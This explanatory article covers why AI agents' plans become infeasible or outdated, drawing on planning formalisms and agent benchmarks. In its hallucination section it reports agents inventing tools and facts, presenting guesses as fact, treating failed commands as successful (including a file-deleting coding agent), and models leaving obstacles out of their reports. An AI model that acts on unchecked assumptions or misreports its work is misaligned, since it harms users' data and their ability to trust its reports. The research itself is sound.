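# Infeasible and outdated plans in AI agents: how they arise and how to check for them

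## What a plan is and how it can be false

An AI agent is a program that acts on its surroundings as well as producing text. In the agents discussed here, a large language model (a program trained to continue text) chooses which tools to call and in what order. A tool may be a web search, a database query, a booking system or a robot arm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) defines such an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions from its set of tools.

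A plan includes a prediction that each action will be possible when its turn comes and that the goal will be achieved after the last one. This prediction can be false from the start because some step could never have worked. It can also start out true and become false before the agent acts on the plan.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) reserves the word "agent" for systems that sense or change an environment. It defines an agent as a function from a history (the calls the agent has made and the observations it has received) to its next call. A model that only reasons and then prints a plan adds nothing to that history, however long or well it reasons.

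### Planning ahead and planning as you go

Some agents write the whole plan before any tool runs. Others choose one action, look at the result, then choose the next. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) calls the first approach full-horizon planning and the second single-step planning. A full-horizon planner produces $a_1, \dots, a_T$ from the user's request alone. A single-step planner produces $a_t$ from the request and all earlier actions and observations, $a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}$.

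An agent can compromise by writing the full plan, running it without consulting the model, and going back to the model only when a call fails. Otani and colleagues tried this on questions that an agent answers by searching knowledge bases and Wikipedia. Accuracy was mostly about the same as with single-step planning, for a half to a third of the tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter a model's use). On one set of questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 80.4% planning ahead and 80.6% planning step by step, with about 44,000 input tokens per question against 119,000. But these tasks only involve looking things up. A failed lookup wastes some tokens and changes nothing else, so the agent can safely wait for a failure to reveal that the plan was wrong. An agent that cancels tickets can't safely wait, because it may already have cancelled one by the time a call fails.

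An agent also may not follow the plan it writes. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans, then gave each plan to a step-by-step loop running the same model. They report that 22–45% of runs kept the declared steps in order across benchmarks of simulated household tasks, web browsing and software repair, though their results also include one model at 12% on the software tasks. On the household tasks, 37–50% of runs kept to plans of four or five steps, but only 5–21% kept to plans of six or seven. The measure is rough, since the automatic scorer agreed only modestly with human annotators, though the annotators agreed with each other hardly any better. A check of a written plan therefore applies to the run only if something makes the agent follow the plan.

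### A worked example

A traveller has a ticket for a morning flight and wants to go in the evening instead. An AI agent plans to check how many seats are left on the evening flight, cancel the old ticket, book the new seat and send a confirmation.

The state is the set of facts that matter to the task at a given moment. Here those facts are which ticket the traveller holds, how many evening seats remain, what the fare allows, and whether the confirmation has been sent. A precondition is a fact that must be true for an action to be possible or permitted. An effect is a change that the action makes to the state. The goal is the set of facts that the agent has to bring about, in this case that the traveller holds an evening ticket and has a confirmation.

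| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Read evening seats | None | None in the world; the agent receives a number |
| Cancel morning ticket | Traveller holds it; fare allows cancellation | Traveller holds no ticket |
| Book evening seat | A seat is free; traveller holds no other ticket for the route | Traveller holds the evening ticket; one seat fewer |
| Send confirmation | Traveller holds the evening ticket | Traveller has the confirmation |

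(Assume that this airline refuses to sell one person two tickets for the same route on the same day. That is why the cancellation comes before the booking.)

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues write a task as $\Pi = \langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $s_0$ the start state and $G$ the set of goal states. The transition function $\gamma$ takes a state and an action and gives the next state. It is a partial function, so $\gamma(s,a)$ has no value when the preconditions of $a$ fail in $s$. A plan $\langle a_1, \dots, a_T \rangle$ is executable if every $\gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)$ has a value, with $s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)$. It is valid if it is executable and $s_T$ lies in $G$.

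In the flight example, $s_1$ equals $s_0$ because reading the seat count doesn't change the state. The traveller has no ticket in $s_2$, has the evening ticket in $s_3$, and has both the ticket and the confirmation in $s_4$, so the plan is valid. Without the last step, the plan would still be executable but would not reach the goal.

Whether a plan is valid depends on the model. If $\gamma$ omits the fare rule, the plan is valid in the model but fails at the airline. In general, nobody can list all of an action's preconditions, a difficulty that the lecture slides *Planning and Acting* call by its traditional name, the qualification problem.

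### Three ways for the same plan to fail

Suppose first that the airline's interface has tools for reading, for cancelling and for sending messages, but none for booking, and the model has made up the booking tool. Then $a_3$ is not in $A$, so the sequence is not a plan for this task. In the test environment of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, a call to an unknown tool returns an error and leaves the state unchanged. By then, though, the cancellation has gone through and the traveller has no ticket.

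Now suppose the booking tool exists but the fare forbids cancellation. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes how to compile written policies into automatic gates on tool calls, includes such a rule for an airline. An agent may cancel a reservation only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. A customer who bought an economy ticket three days ago and has changed their mind meets none of these conditions, so $\gamma(s_1, \text{cancel})$ has no value.

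A tool does not always refuse an action whose precondition is false. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for conversational agents, forbids changes to basic economy flights and warns that the programming interface does not check this, so a forbidden call may succeed. An agent that relies on error messages to learn what the tools can do may never learn that an action was forbidden. This is why the definition of a precondition includes the words "possible or permitted".

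In the last case, the tool exists, the fare allows cancellation, and the agent correctly reads that one seat is left. Then another customer buys that seat. The agent cancels the morning ticket, tries to book the seat, and fails.

Travelport, which supplies airline booking systems, warns developers that a seat may become unavailable between the end of the search session and the booking. According to Duffel's *What happens when an offer expires*, a flight offer from its interface usually lasts around half an hour, and trying to book it after that returns an error. Duffel's *Why should I refresh offers during the search and book flow* advises developers to fetch the chosen offer again before asking for passenger details, because the flight may no longer be available or its price may have risen.

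### Infeasible and stale

A plan is infeasible if it was already invalid in the state in which the agent made it, as when a tool is missing or the fare rules forbid a step. A plan is stale if it was valid when the agent made it but depends on a fact that has since changed in a way that matters, as when the last seat sells.

The tuple above cannot represent that sale, because $\gamma$ gives a next state only for the agent's own actions. *Current Trends in Automated Planning* (Nau, 2007) uses a model that also includes a set $E$ of events, which are changes of state that the executor of the plan does not control. Classical planning, the most studied branch of the field, assumes that $E$ is empty and ignores any change that happens while the planner is working. Under those assumptions no plan can go stale. Including events lets us distinguish the two faults. A plan is infeasible if it is not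 valid from the state $s$ in which the agent made it. It is stale if it was valid from $s$, but events have since left the world in a state $s'$ from which the remaining steps no longer reach the goal. Not every change makes a plan stale. If the evening flight has forty seats left and sells one, the plan still works.

A plan is infeasible if it could not have worked when the agent made it, and stale if it could have worked then but no longer can. This depends on the state of the world at the time of planning, regardless of what the agent believed or whether the fault concerns a rule, a tool, a seat or a price. For example, under the 24-hour rule, an agent that plans a cancellation 23 hours after the booking has a valid plan. If it waits two hours to cancel, the plan is stale, although the rule hasn't changed. But if an agent plans to book a seat using an hour-old search result, and the seat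 sold forty minutes ago, the plan was infeasible from the start, even though the seat was free when the agent searched.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An agent can discover the sale by checking the seat count again, but more checking won't give it a booking tool it lacks. And even the most thorough check of the plan at 9:00 can't rule out a sale at 9:05.

### Inspecting and changing

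Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues take from the planning literature a distinction between epistemic actions, which inspect the world without changing it, and ontic actions, which change it. Reading the seat count is epistemic, while cancelling, booking and sending are ontic. An agent can repeat an inspection simply by making another call, but it may have no way to reverse a change, since an airline doesn't have to sell a cancelled seat back.

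An inspection result may be outdated as soon as the inspection ends. The agent's history still contains a count of one available seat after that seat is taken, and a single-step planner relies on that history just as a full-horizon planner relies on its plan. Planning one step at a time therefore doesn't protect the agent from outdated information unless it inspects again.

In experiments by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, agents seldom checked the state before acting. The 50 tasks covered five domains, such as stacking blocks and assigning hospital beds. The environment checked every action against a hidden model in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation for actions, preconditions, effects and goals) and ended the run if a precondition failed. The instructions advised agents to query the state when unsure, but they did so before only 7.3% of their state-changing actions,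 and never in 58% of the runs in which they acted. Impossible actions ended about two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks.

These figures are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, because the models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, chosen because they do no long reasoning before answering. The test worlds were also static. Nothing moved unless the agent moved it, so an agent that kept perfect track of the world would have had no need to look. The lack of looking also can't be the whole explanation, because the same models did better when they wrote a complete plan with no chance to look. The best configuration solved 78% of solvable tasks that way, against 40% when acting. The paper suggests that the acting agents may have committed to single actions before they had a whole plan. Not looking would presumably do more harm in a world that changes without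 the agent, such as one where seats sell.

### When to check, and how far ahead

Dantas and colleagues sort checks by whether they happen before execution, before each action, or afterwards. Of the 38 studies in their review, the checks happen before execution in 15, during it in 8, and afterwards in 6. In the rest, they happen at no definite time.

A check before execution covers the whole plan. A validator, for example, is a program that uses fixed rules to test a plan against an explicit model. If the model includes the list of tools and the fare rules, this check shows that the booking tool is missing or the cancellation is forbidden while the traveller still has a ticket. It cannot detect a sale that happens after the check. It also needs a complete plan, which a single-step planner never produces.

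Checking before each action works for either style of planning and uses the current state of the world. It would show that the seat was no longer available before the agent tried to book it. But it cannot cover steps that the agent has not yet generated, and it would come too late to prevent the cancellation one step earlier.

A check after the run can show that the traveller has no ticket, or that the booking tool reported success when no booking exists. It comes too late to prevent errors in that run, but someone can then fix the problem or correct the agent for next time.

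*Planning and acting in the real world*, a set of lecture slides by Lascarides, distinguishes two ways to check a plan while it is running. Action monitoring checks whether the next action is feasible, and plan monitoring checks whether the rest of the plan is. Lascarides points out that action monitoring lets everything run until something fails. Suppose the last seat sells just after the agent reads the count. Before cancelling, an agent with action monitoring confirms that the traveller holds the morning ticket and that the fare allows cancellation. Both are true, so it cancels, and it finds that there is no seat only when it tries to book.

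Plan monitoring needs a list of what the rest of the plan depends on. *Planning and Acting* gives the rule: take all the preconditions of the remaining steps, and strike out those that the remaining steps themselves supply. One can compute the list backwards from the goal. Let $R_k$ be the facts that must hold just before step $k$, with the goal itself as $R_{T+1}$. Then

$$R_k = \text{pre}(a_k) \cup \big(R_{k+1} \setminus \text{eff}(a_k)\big),$$

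provided that step $k$ destroys nothing in $R_{k+1}$. For the flight, the confirmation step needs only the evening ticket. The booking step supplies that ticket, and needs a free seat and no other ticket for the route. The cancellation takes care of the other ticket. So $R_2$, the list to check before cancelling, contains three facts: the traveller holds the morning ticket, the fare allows cancellation, and an evening seat is free. The third has nothing to do with cancelling, and it is the one that keeps the traveller from losing both flights.

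Plan monitoring can also show that the agent can skip steps. Suppose the airline has already moved the traveller to the evening flight. An agent that checks only its next action finds no morning ticket to cancel and learns only that it cannot continue as planned. An agent that also compares the state with the lists for later steps finds that $R_4$, which contains only the evening ticket, already holds, so it can skip to the confirmation. If the check shows that the plan can no longer work, the agent has to repair it or make a new one. Even a full check of $R_2$ leaves a gap, because someone else can still buy the evening seat while the agent is cancelling the morning ticket.

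## Plans that rely on things that do not exist or never happened

One version of the flight plan failed because the model had made up a booking tool. A plan can also fail when the tool exists but the call to it fails, and the agent carries on as if it had worked. The agent might then send the traveller a confirmation for a seat that nobody has booked. In both cases, the plan is infeasible because the remaining steps were already invalid when the agent chose them. Researchers tend to call both mistakes "hallucination", a word borrowed from work on chatbots, where it means text that the facts or the input don't support.

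### Requests for something absent

A request can contain a false assumption. "Put the knives in the dishwasher" assumes there is a dishwasher, and "Cancel my insured booking" assumes the booking is insured. Under the airline policy described earlier, insurance may determine whether the agent is allowed to cancel. A model that accepts such a request without checking it makes a plan that relies on an object or permission that does not exist.

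In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with simulated household robots. They gave each model a task in plain English and a list of the objects in the scene, with the states each object could be in. The model had to return goals, such as "the washing machine is on" or "the soap is in the washing machine", in a formal notation that other software could plan from. The study therefore measures errors in the goals, one stage before the plan. The team altered tasks from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, in four ways to make 2,574 prompts in which the request did not match the scene.

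| Change to the prompt | Example | GPT-4o | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention an absent object in the request | A laundry task now mentions a refrigerator | 3% | 0–81% |
| Remove a needed object from the scene | A laundry task with no washing machine | 31% | 8–55% |
| Rename the objects in the scene | The scene has a "washer", the request a "washing machine" | 27% | 7–37% |
| Replace the whole scene | A laundry task in a scene with only a table and a plate | 61% | 20–71% |

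The percentages are for VirtualHome and give the share of absent objects, or of replaced names, that appeared in the model's goals. The 12 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two versions of Gemini, and open models with about 8 to 123 billion parameters. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate in every row.

Some rows are more worrying than others. A model that writes "washing machine" for "washer" has identified the right object, although a program that looks up the name will find nothing. Mentioning an absent object can also be harmless. In one example, the request included a warning not to bump into a printer, and the model set the goal of not touching the printer. A robot in a room without a printer meets that goal automatically, but the goal still counts as an error. The removed objects and replaced scenes are better evidence about infeasible plans, because in those cases the model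 sets a goal that the robot can't reach.

Learned expectation seems to be part of the reason a model adds a washing machine to a room that has none. When the researchers removed both the soap and the washing machine, models tended to put back the machine but not the soap. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards things that usually occur together. Differences between the two simulators fit this explanation. BEHAVIOR requests name the objects and specify where to put them, and no model's rate there exceeded 29% on any of the four changes. A VirtualHome request may be as vague as "write an email", so the model has to supply the computer and keyboard from general knowledge, and it sometimes supplies things that the scene lacks.

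A model can add an object even after noticing that it is missing. Chakraborty and colleagues looked at the written reasoning of two small models trained to think before answering, and both had noticed that there was no washing machine. One added it anyway, reasoning that "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it". More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Gemini 2.5 Flash named 62% of the absent objects in replaced VirtualHome scenes with its reasoning switched on, compared with 47% with it switched off.

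Some plans named only objects that were present but still got the task wrong, so checking that the objects exist would not catch them. When the needed objects were missing, the researchers wanted the model to refuse or return an empty set of goals. They examined answers from five of the larger models that named nothing absent. In replaced scenes, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined in 74% of these answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66%, but Llama 3.3 70B declined in only 19% and Mistral Large in 17%. In the rest, the models set a different goal using objects that were in the room. For example, a model asked to turn on an absent washing machine turned on the shower, and a model asked to pick up an absent cat wrote that there was no cat and set the goal of picking up some clothes.

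(When the researchers removed a single object, the five models declined in just 3–20% of such answers. That standard may be too strict, since a user who has run out of soap may still want the clothes in the machine.)

The team tried two ways of getting three of the smaller models to correct themselves. In replaced scenes, telling the model that its answer was inconsistent with the scene and asking it to try again lowered the rates only from 66–71% to 55–61%. Listing the absent objects by name brought the rates down to 25–42%, but the models still put many of those objects in their goals. A program that can produce that list could instead reject any answer that includes an object on it, which seems safer.

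### Wrong ideas about tools

For an agent that works through software, the missing object is more often a tool, file or package. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) mentions a coding agent that forced through a bug fix by including a package that does not exist.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), explains how such errors can arise when an agent chooses a tool. An agent with a large toolbox first retrieves a short list of candidates, then selects one and fills in its parameters, and an error can occur at each stage.

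An agent knows an unfamiliar tool mainly through its description. If the description is incomplete or wrong, the agent can reason correctly and still make a bad tool call. Suppose an airline describes a tool as "changes a booking" when it only cancels the old ticket. An agent that trusts the description will expect the traveller to have a new seat.

Even a good description may conflict with what the model learned in training, because that knowledge is fixed in the model's parameters while developers keep changing interfaces and withdrawing tools. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent may confidently call a tool that is outdated or no longer valid and assume the call succeeded.

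Some tasks have no suitable tool. Retrieval may still return candidates, and an agent that doesn't recognise that none of them will do picks an irrelevant tool or makes one up. Agents can also make up parameters. If the plan does not specify which of two evening flights to book, the agent may invent a flight number because the call requires one. Lin and colleagues call the missing skill "solvability awareness", the ability to tell whether a plan can be carried out with the available tools and information. Their survey collects causes from other people's work, so it doesn't establish which is most common.

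### Guessing instead of saying "unknown"

An agent that lacks a fact can look it up, ask someone or guess. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, an agent asks a coworker for a list of the people at a meeting, and the coworker asks which department organised it. The agent's instructions and history don't contain the answer. DeepSeek-chat replied that it was the Engineering department and asked for the list again. GPT-4o also stated an answer as fact. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user who had set the task.

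MIRAGE-Bench collects situations like this one. Zhang and colleagues call an action a hallucination if it is unfaithful to something in front of the agent:

- the task instructions, as when it pursues a goal that the user never stated;
- the history of the run, as when it repeats a step it has completed;
- the current observation, as when it clicks a button that isn't on the page.

This tests whether the action fits the agent's information, not whether the action is possible. An agent that faithfully follows an outdated note can still have an infeasible plan, and an agent can easily send Huang Jie a made-up answer that its information doesn't support.

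Such errors are hard to reproduce because an agent rarely takes the same path twice. Zhang and colleagues ran agents on tasks from six existing benchmarks, covering websites, office work, software repair and customer service. They hand-picked moments when an agent was likely to go wrong but had enough evidence to choose correctly. They saved a snapshot of everything the agent could see at each moment and used a model, o4-mini, to write variations. Given a snapshot, each tested model had to produce only the next action. A separate call to o4-mini graded that action as faithful, hallucinated or incomplete. An action was incomplete if, for instance, the agent kept searching for a missing field without reporting that it was missing.

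The snapshots cover questions that the agent can't answer, pages that did not change as expected, unachievable goals, unclear instructions, histories with repeated or failed actions, and pop-ups. Across all of them, the share of hallucinated actions ranged from 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44% for Llama 3.1 70B, with GPT-4o at 34%. These ranges leave out two DeepSeek models that couldn't take in some of the longer snapshots. On questions like Huang Jie's, the range was 32–50%. Pop-ups misled models least often, and none more than 15% of the time.

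These rates don't represent ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues chose moments at which agents tend to fail. An agent tested on a frozen snapshot also can't click the missing button, get an error and recover. The grader agreed with human annotators on only 76% of a sample of 160 actions, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. Zhang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training for open-ended conversation encourages the guessing, because users often like it when a chatbot fills gaps plausibly.

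The models in both experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates may not hold for current ones. DeepSeek-chat's and GPT-4o's guesses about Huang Jie are also only indirect evidence about plans. Whether a model guesses at a date or admits it doesn't know may not predict whether it lists a directory before naming a file in it, or checks that its last command worked.

### Believing that a failed step worked

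Lin and colleagues use the term "execution hallucinations" for cases where an agent claims to have completed steps it never carried out. They list two types, choosing a wrong or non-existent tool and filling in the parameters wrongly. But a correct call to the right tool can also fail. In an example from their survey, a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time a network delay or system error leaves them on. An agent that then reports the lights as off fits the definition of an execution hallucination, though it made neither of the two errors.

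The survey's account of how an agent keeps track of the world helps to explain what goes wrong. The agent can't see the true state directly, so it maintains a belief $b_t$ about it. After each action $a_t$ it forms a new belief $b_{t+1}$ from the old one, the action, its memory, the feedback it received and what it now observes. Now compare a shortcut that ignores the observation. If we treat the belief as a single state and use the transition function from the previous section, the shortcut is

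$$b_{t+1} = \gamma(b_t, a_t).$$

An agent takes a shortcut when it updates its beliefs with the expected effects of its action instead of observing the actual effects. When the action succeeds, both methods produce the same beliefs, so successes don't show which one the agent is using. After a failure, the shortcut leaves the agent with a false belief, and it plans its next steps from that belief.

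In one MIRAGE-Bench snapshot, an agent has to send several people messages about their passwords. After messaging Mike Chen, it tries to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but it formats the click command incorrectly and the page does not change. Although the page still shows the conversation with Mike, the agent assumes that it has reached Mark and sends Mark's password information to Mike. Agents hallucinated between 21% and 56% of actions in snapshots where the page had not changed as expected. They still hallucinated 19–40% of actions in snapshots where the history contained an action that the environment had explicitly flagged as wrong.

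In July 2025, an agent with a false belief of this kind apparently destroyed a user's files. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), Gupta asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. The agent recognised that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed a reasonable plan, which was to create a new folder and move the files there.

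The command to create the folder failed, and the agent did not notice. It went on to move the files one by one. By Gupta's analysis, the Windows move command renames a file if the destination does not exist. Each file therefore received the name of the missing folder, and each overwrote the one before. With three files, A, B and C, and an intended folder called "new", the sequence would be:

| Command | The agent's belief | The disk |
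|---|---|---|
| Create folder "new" | "new" exists and is empty | A, B and C are where they were; no "new" |
| Move A to "new" | "new" contains A | A is now a file called "new" |
| Move B to "new" | "new" contains A and B | B is now called "new"; A is gone |
| Move C to "new" | "new" contains all three | C is now called "new"; A and B are gone |

Gupta couldn't find the folder and asked the agent to undo its work. The agent tried to recover the files from that folder, which had never existed. The attempt failed because of the same false belief that had caused the loss.

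The agent's planned moves required the folder to exist, but the move command ran without it and did something else, which the agent mistook for success. Gupta blamed the lack of a "read-after-write" check, which means reading something back after changing it to confirm that the change took place. Listing the directory once after the first command would have been enough to show that the folder was missing. After the first move, the agent would also have had to check whether "new" was a file or a folder, because by then a file with that name existed.

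The evidence for this incident comes from the user. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates it to 21 July and cites Gupta's bug report and what it calls a purported record of the full session. The account is detailed enough to illustrate the problem, but a single case can't show how often it happens.

An agent may also notice a failure and leave it out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that these two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. The finding is about what the models report, so it doesn't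 show that they believed the file was there. But a user who trusts such a report may plan further work around a result the agent never produced.

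## Plans whose steps cannot be carried out in the order given

Even if every tool in a plan exists, a step can fail because the earlier steps have not produced a state that meets its preconditions. Suppose an agent tries to book a traveller on an evening flight before cancelling their ticket for the morning flight. The airline refuses the booking because the traveller still holds another ticket for the route. The booking would have worked if the agent had cancelled the morning ticket first.

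An agent may write a plan with its steps in an unworkable order because it has lost track of what earlier steps changed or overlooked a precondition. Sometimes no order would work. For example, if a traveller can't book a new ticket until the old one is cancelled, and the old one can't be cancelled, the agent should report that it can't make the swap.

### Losing track of earlier steps

Blocksworld, a standard test in planning research, consists of blocks on a table and a robot arm that can hold one block at a time. The arm can lift a block only if the arm is empty and nothing sits on top of the block. Suppose A sits on B, C stands beside them, and the goal is to have B on C. A planner might write these three steps:

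| Step | Preconditions | State just before the step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift A off B | A is clear; arm is empty | Both hold | B is clear; arm holds A |
| Pick up B | B is clear; arm is empty | B is clear, but the arm holds A | Impossible |
| Stack B on C | Arm holds B; C is clear | Never reached | None |

The plan accounts for the first step clearing B, but not for it filling the arm. Putting A on the table before the next step would fix this. A classical planner, a program that searches possible sequences of actions, can't make this mistake because it stores the state and updates it after every action. A language model has to work out the current state from the problem and the steps it has already written.

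In experiments by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 46–64% of the complete plans that models wrote for solvable tasks contained an impossible action, depending on the prompt. These plans made up 89% of the failures. Another 2.5–9% of plans contained only possible actions but did not reach the goal.

Newer models also struggle in a more detailed setting. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models write plans for 100 cooking tasks averaging about 27 actions each. A program then ran each plan in a simulated kitchen with 77 kinds of action and 262 objects. Gemini 3 Flash did best, but only 17% of its plans were free of errors, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the plans contained a step that was impossible when its turn came, such as grabbing something with full hands. This happened in 66% of plans from Gemini 3 Flash, 74% from GPT-5.4 and 85% from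 Claude Opus 4.6.

Many plans also contained what Lu and colleagues call latent failures, which don't prevent any action from being carried out. For example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every action succeeds, but the salad is unsafe to eat. Depending on the model, 29% to 56% of plans had a latent failure, and most of these failures were irreversible. An ordinary check of preconditions could miss the problem with the salad, because the plan counts as invalid only if the model of the world includes contamination.

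Lu and colleagues also prompted the models to reason explicitly about the state before each action. This cut latent failures by up to 72%, which suggests the models often had the relevant knowledge about kitchens but failed to apply it to the current state.

A plan can pass a validity check and still have steps in a bad order. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) compares plans written by language models with plans found by search. After one repair attempt, 23% of planning turns with the small open model gpt-oss-20b still ended in an invalid plan, compared with 19% with Qwen3-32B and 4% with GPT-5 mini. Search had its largest lead over the models on tasks where one tool depends on a state that another tool sets. Only 17% of the models' planning turns on those tasks ended in an invalid plan, and much of the gap came from plans that passed the check but took extra or misordered steps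 that changed the state.

### Sorting the errors

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts planning errors into six categories. The paper tests 12 models on 4,209 cases that involve text, images or video. In 1,109 of these cases, the model had to write a complete plan before acting. For two of the models, the table shows the percentage of these plans that contained each type of error. A plan can contain several errors.

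| Category | What goes wrong | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal understanding | The plan pursues something the user did not ask for | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Incompleteness | The plan leaves out part of the task | 2.9 | 33.5 |
| Constraint violation | The plan breaks an explicit instruction or limit | 16.4 | 43.7 |
| Logic | The order is impossible, a prerequisite is missing, or the reasoning is circular | 6.3 | 36.4 |
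| Tool use | The plan misuses a tool or mistakes its purpose | 2.3 | 15.2 |
| Hallucination | The plan relies on invented facts or results | 3.8 | 9.3 |

GPT-5's plans were fully correct in 74.5% of cases and GPT-4o's in 19.5%. The logic category covers most of the faults described above, but GPT-5 broke stated constraints more than twice as often as it made logic errors. A broken constraint can make a plan infeasible too. (A language model did the grading, so these figures are less certain than results from a validator.)

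When Sun and colleagues gave the models a partly finished task and asked for the next one, two or three actions, every model did worse with each added action. Adding irrelevant tools also reduced accuracy more on complete plans than on single steps. With up to ten added, GPT-5's share of correct complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its share of correct next steps fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%. A complete plan requires more tool choices, so there are more chances to choose wrongly.

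### How errors compound

If each step of a plan succeeds with probability $p$, errors are independent, and the agent can't recover from them, then a plan of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 98% per step, a 30-step plan succeeds with probability $0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$.

| Reliability per step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 92% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
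| 99% | 96% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

An error rate of 2% per step has little effect on the four-step flight plan, but it would make a 100-step plan fail most of the time. Small improvements in per-step reliability therefore matter a lot for long tasks.

Real agents often break both assumptions. They can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. An agent that gets 98% of steps right and fixes half its errors does as well as one that gets 99% right, which raises its chance of completing 30 steps from 55% to 74%. But one error can also lead to more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make further mistakes once its context contains earlier ones. Using annotated failures, the paper estimates that something similar happened in roughly 20% of those on GAIA (questions for a general assistant),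 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates depend on subjective judgements about which steps were wrong.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats the independent-error formula as a useful baseline that experiments haven't confirmed. It finds that runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what will make one fail.

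Agents can also fail at long tasks when the plan is easy. *LEAD* (2026) reports that failures on long puzzles often come from errors in carrying out many simple steps, even when the researchers supply the plan. To improve an agent, developers therefore need to know whether it chose the wrong action or chose the right one but did something else.

### Separating planning errors from execution errors

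Jeong, Kim and Lee (2026), in *TAPE*, measured planning errors and execution errors separately. They call an action viable if the agent still has some chance of reaching the goal after it. The agent makes a planning error when it chooses an action in its reasoning that isn't viable. It makes an execution error, which they call a sampling error, when it outputs a different action from the one it chose. In one example, the model reasoned correctly that the next move was to push a box to the right, then output "up".

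Let $\epsilon_p$ be the rate of planning errors per step and $\epsilon_s$ the rate of execution errors. An execution error may ruin a good choice, with probability $\delta_b$, or accidentally rescue a bad one, with probability $\delta_r$. A step is viable with probability

$$q = (1-\epsilon_p)(1-\epsilon_s\delta_b) + \epsilon_p\epsilon_s\delta_r.$$

The first term covers a viable choice that no execution error spoils, and the second covers a bad choice that an execution error happens to correct. If a task needs at least $T$ steps and the rates stay constant, the chance of success is at most $q^T$.

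Jeong and colleagues estimated the rates in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them. A box pushed into a corner may stay there for good. They allowed the agent only two moves more than the shortest solution, so that wasted moves could also put the goal out of reach. A search program checked whether the agent could still reach the goal after each intended move. All three agents below used GPT-4.1-mini, on maps whose shortest solution took six moves.

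| Agent | Planning errors | Execution errors | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, which reasons and acts one step at a time | 50.7% | 8.3% | 5% |
| Plan-and-Act, which writes a full plan first | 47.7% | 4.7% | 17% |
| TAPE | 36.7% | 0.0% | 46% |

Writing a plan first nearly halved the execution errors but barely changed the planning errors. TAPE addresses both kinds of error. The model writes four plans and merges them into a graph wherever they pass through the same state. A solver then selects a path through the graph, so the path can combine the start of one plan with the end of another. The software forces the model to output exactly the next action on that path. If the resulting state differs from the predicted one, the agent makes a new graph.

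The results also show why $p^n$ can be misleading. With TAPE's error rates, the bound for six moves is $(1-0.367)^6$, or about 6%, yet the agent solved 46% of the puzzles. This is probably because no move can reach the goal after a fatal push, so every later move in that run also counts as a planning error. These repeated errors make the average error rate higher than the chance of a first mistake. This matches the survey's description of runs that either go well or derail.

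TAPE's success rate fell from 46% to 36% when the researchers let the model choose its output freely, to 38% when they removed replanning, and to 42% when they let the model choose the path instead of the solver. With 100 runs per version, the last difference could easily be chance. Without any of the three components, the success rate was 11%. TAPE also did better than the other two agents did with four attempts at each step, so extra sampling alone doesn't explain the gain. But GPT-4.1-mini is a small model, and the tight limit on moves suits a method that avoids mistakes instead of recovering from them.

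### Can language models plan?

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues released PlanBench, a set of planning problems whose answers a program could check. According to Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, PlanBench and a companion study showed that models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation. Models did especially badly when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, later did much better but remained unreliable on larger or disguised problems.

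Disguising the names in a planning problem tests whether a model follows the rules or relies on familiar words. If "stack" becomes a random string, the action still has the same preconditions and effects. A classical planner performs identically because it doesn't use the word's meaning.

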